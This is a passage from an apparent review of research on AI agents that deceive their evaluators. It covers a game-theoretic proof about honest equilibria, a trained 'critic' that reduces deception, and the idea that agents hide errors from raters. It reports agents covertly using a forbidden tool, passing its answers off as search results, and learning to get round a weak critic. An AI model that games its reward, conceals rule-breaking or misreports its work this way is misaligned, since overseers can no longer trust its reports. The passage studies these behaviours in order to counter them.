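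Li and colleagues prove that, at every equilibrium in a finite version of this game, the critic reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive if an honest policy is among the truly best ones, the verifier is perfect, and the expected penalty exceeds whatever the agent could gain from the evaluator's errors. The verifier can make some mistakes if the penalty is large enough to allow for them. Suppose a correct accusation scores 1, a correct report of no deception scores 0, and any wrong report scores −1. If these scores can be off by up to 0.4, a correct report of no deception still scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6. Errors of 0.5 or more could reverse that order.

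Three small models were tested on role-playing, question answering and online shopping. In question answering, the agents had access to a forbidden tool that supplied correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised their use of it from under 1 per cent of questions to nearly 100 per cent. Most of this was rule-breaking outside the evaluator's view, which is closer to concealment than to deception. The agents passed off the forbidden answers as ordinary search results on only 5 to 15 per cent of questions.

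Li and colleagues report that the largest model's deception rate in role-playing fell from 69 to 31 per cent during ordinary training. This contradicts their claim that such training drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in all three settings.

Training with the critic cut forbidden tool use to almost zero in both settings that had such tools, and reduced deception in role-playing to 6–9 per cent. The agents also completed more tasks honestly than under any of the comparison methods. A smaller critic supervised the largest agent about as well. Critics that didn't learn were less reliable. With one of them, deception fell at first, then rose sharply as the agent found ways around it. Pittaras's betrayal detector seems to have had the same weakness.

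The method helps when an evaluator lacks the time to inspect everything, but not when the record the critic reads omits what the agent did.

### How an evaluator differs from an opponent

The earlier result that shared rewards remove the motive to mislead doesn't apply here, even when the rater wants the software to work and so has no conflict of interest with the user. The agent's reward is the rater's estimate of success, so the agent can gain from any error in that estimate that it can influence. Hiding a failure increases its reward for much the same reason that bluffing works against a player who always folds.

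The resemblance ends once the observer knows the agent's policy. In the card game with one hidden card, player 1 gains by bluffing even if player 2 knows exactly how often it bluffs, because player 2 must still make a choice that player 1 can exploit. The rater's beliefs, by contrast, directly determine the agent's reward. Lang and colleagues show that if a rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, every policy's apparent value would equal its true value. In the installation example, such a rater would treat every silent log from an error-hiding agent as a failure. Hiding errors would then appear to be worth 1, its true value, and the agent would do better to show them.

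Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. Unlike opponents in self-play, real raters are not automatically trained to detect the agent's deception. Li and colleagues' critic fills this gap. After training, an agent that learned to hide errors from raters may keep hiding them from users who never rate it, even though it no longer gains anything by doing so.

Unlike a player in the fog of war, developers can often change what the observer sees. If the log recorded every failed command and the agent couldn't alter it, the agent could no longer gain by hiding errors, even from a trusting rater. But a language model often writes the summary of its own work, a case that Lang and colleagues exclude by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the world. A rater who relies on such a summary is like the gatherer in the corridor, who can learn where the food is only from the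 scout.
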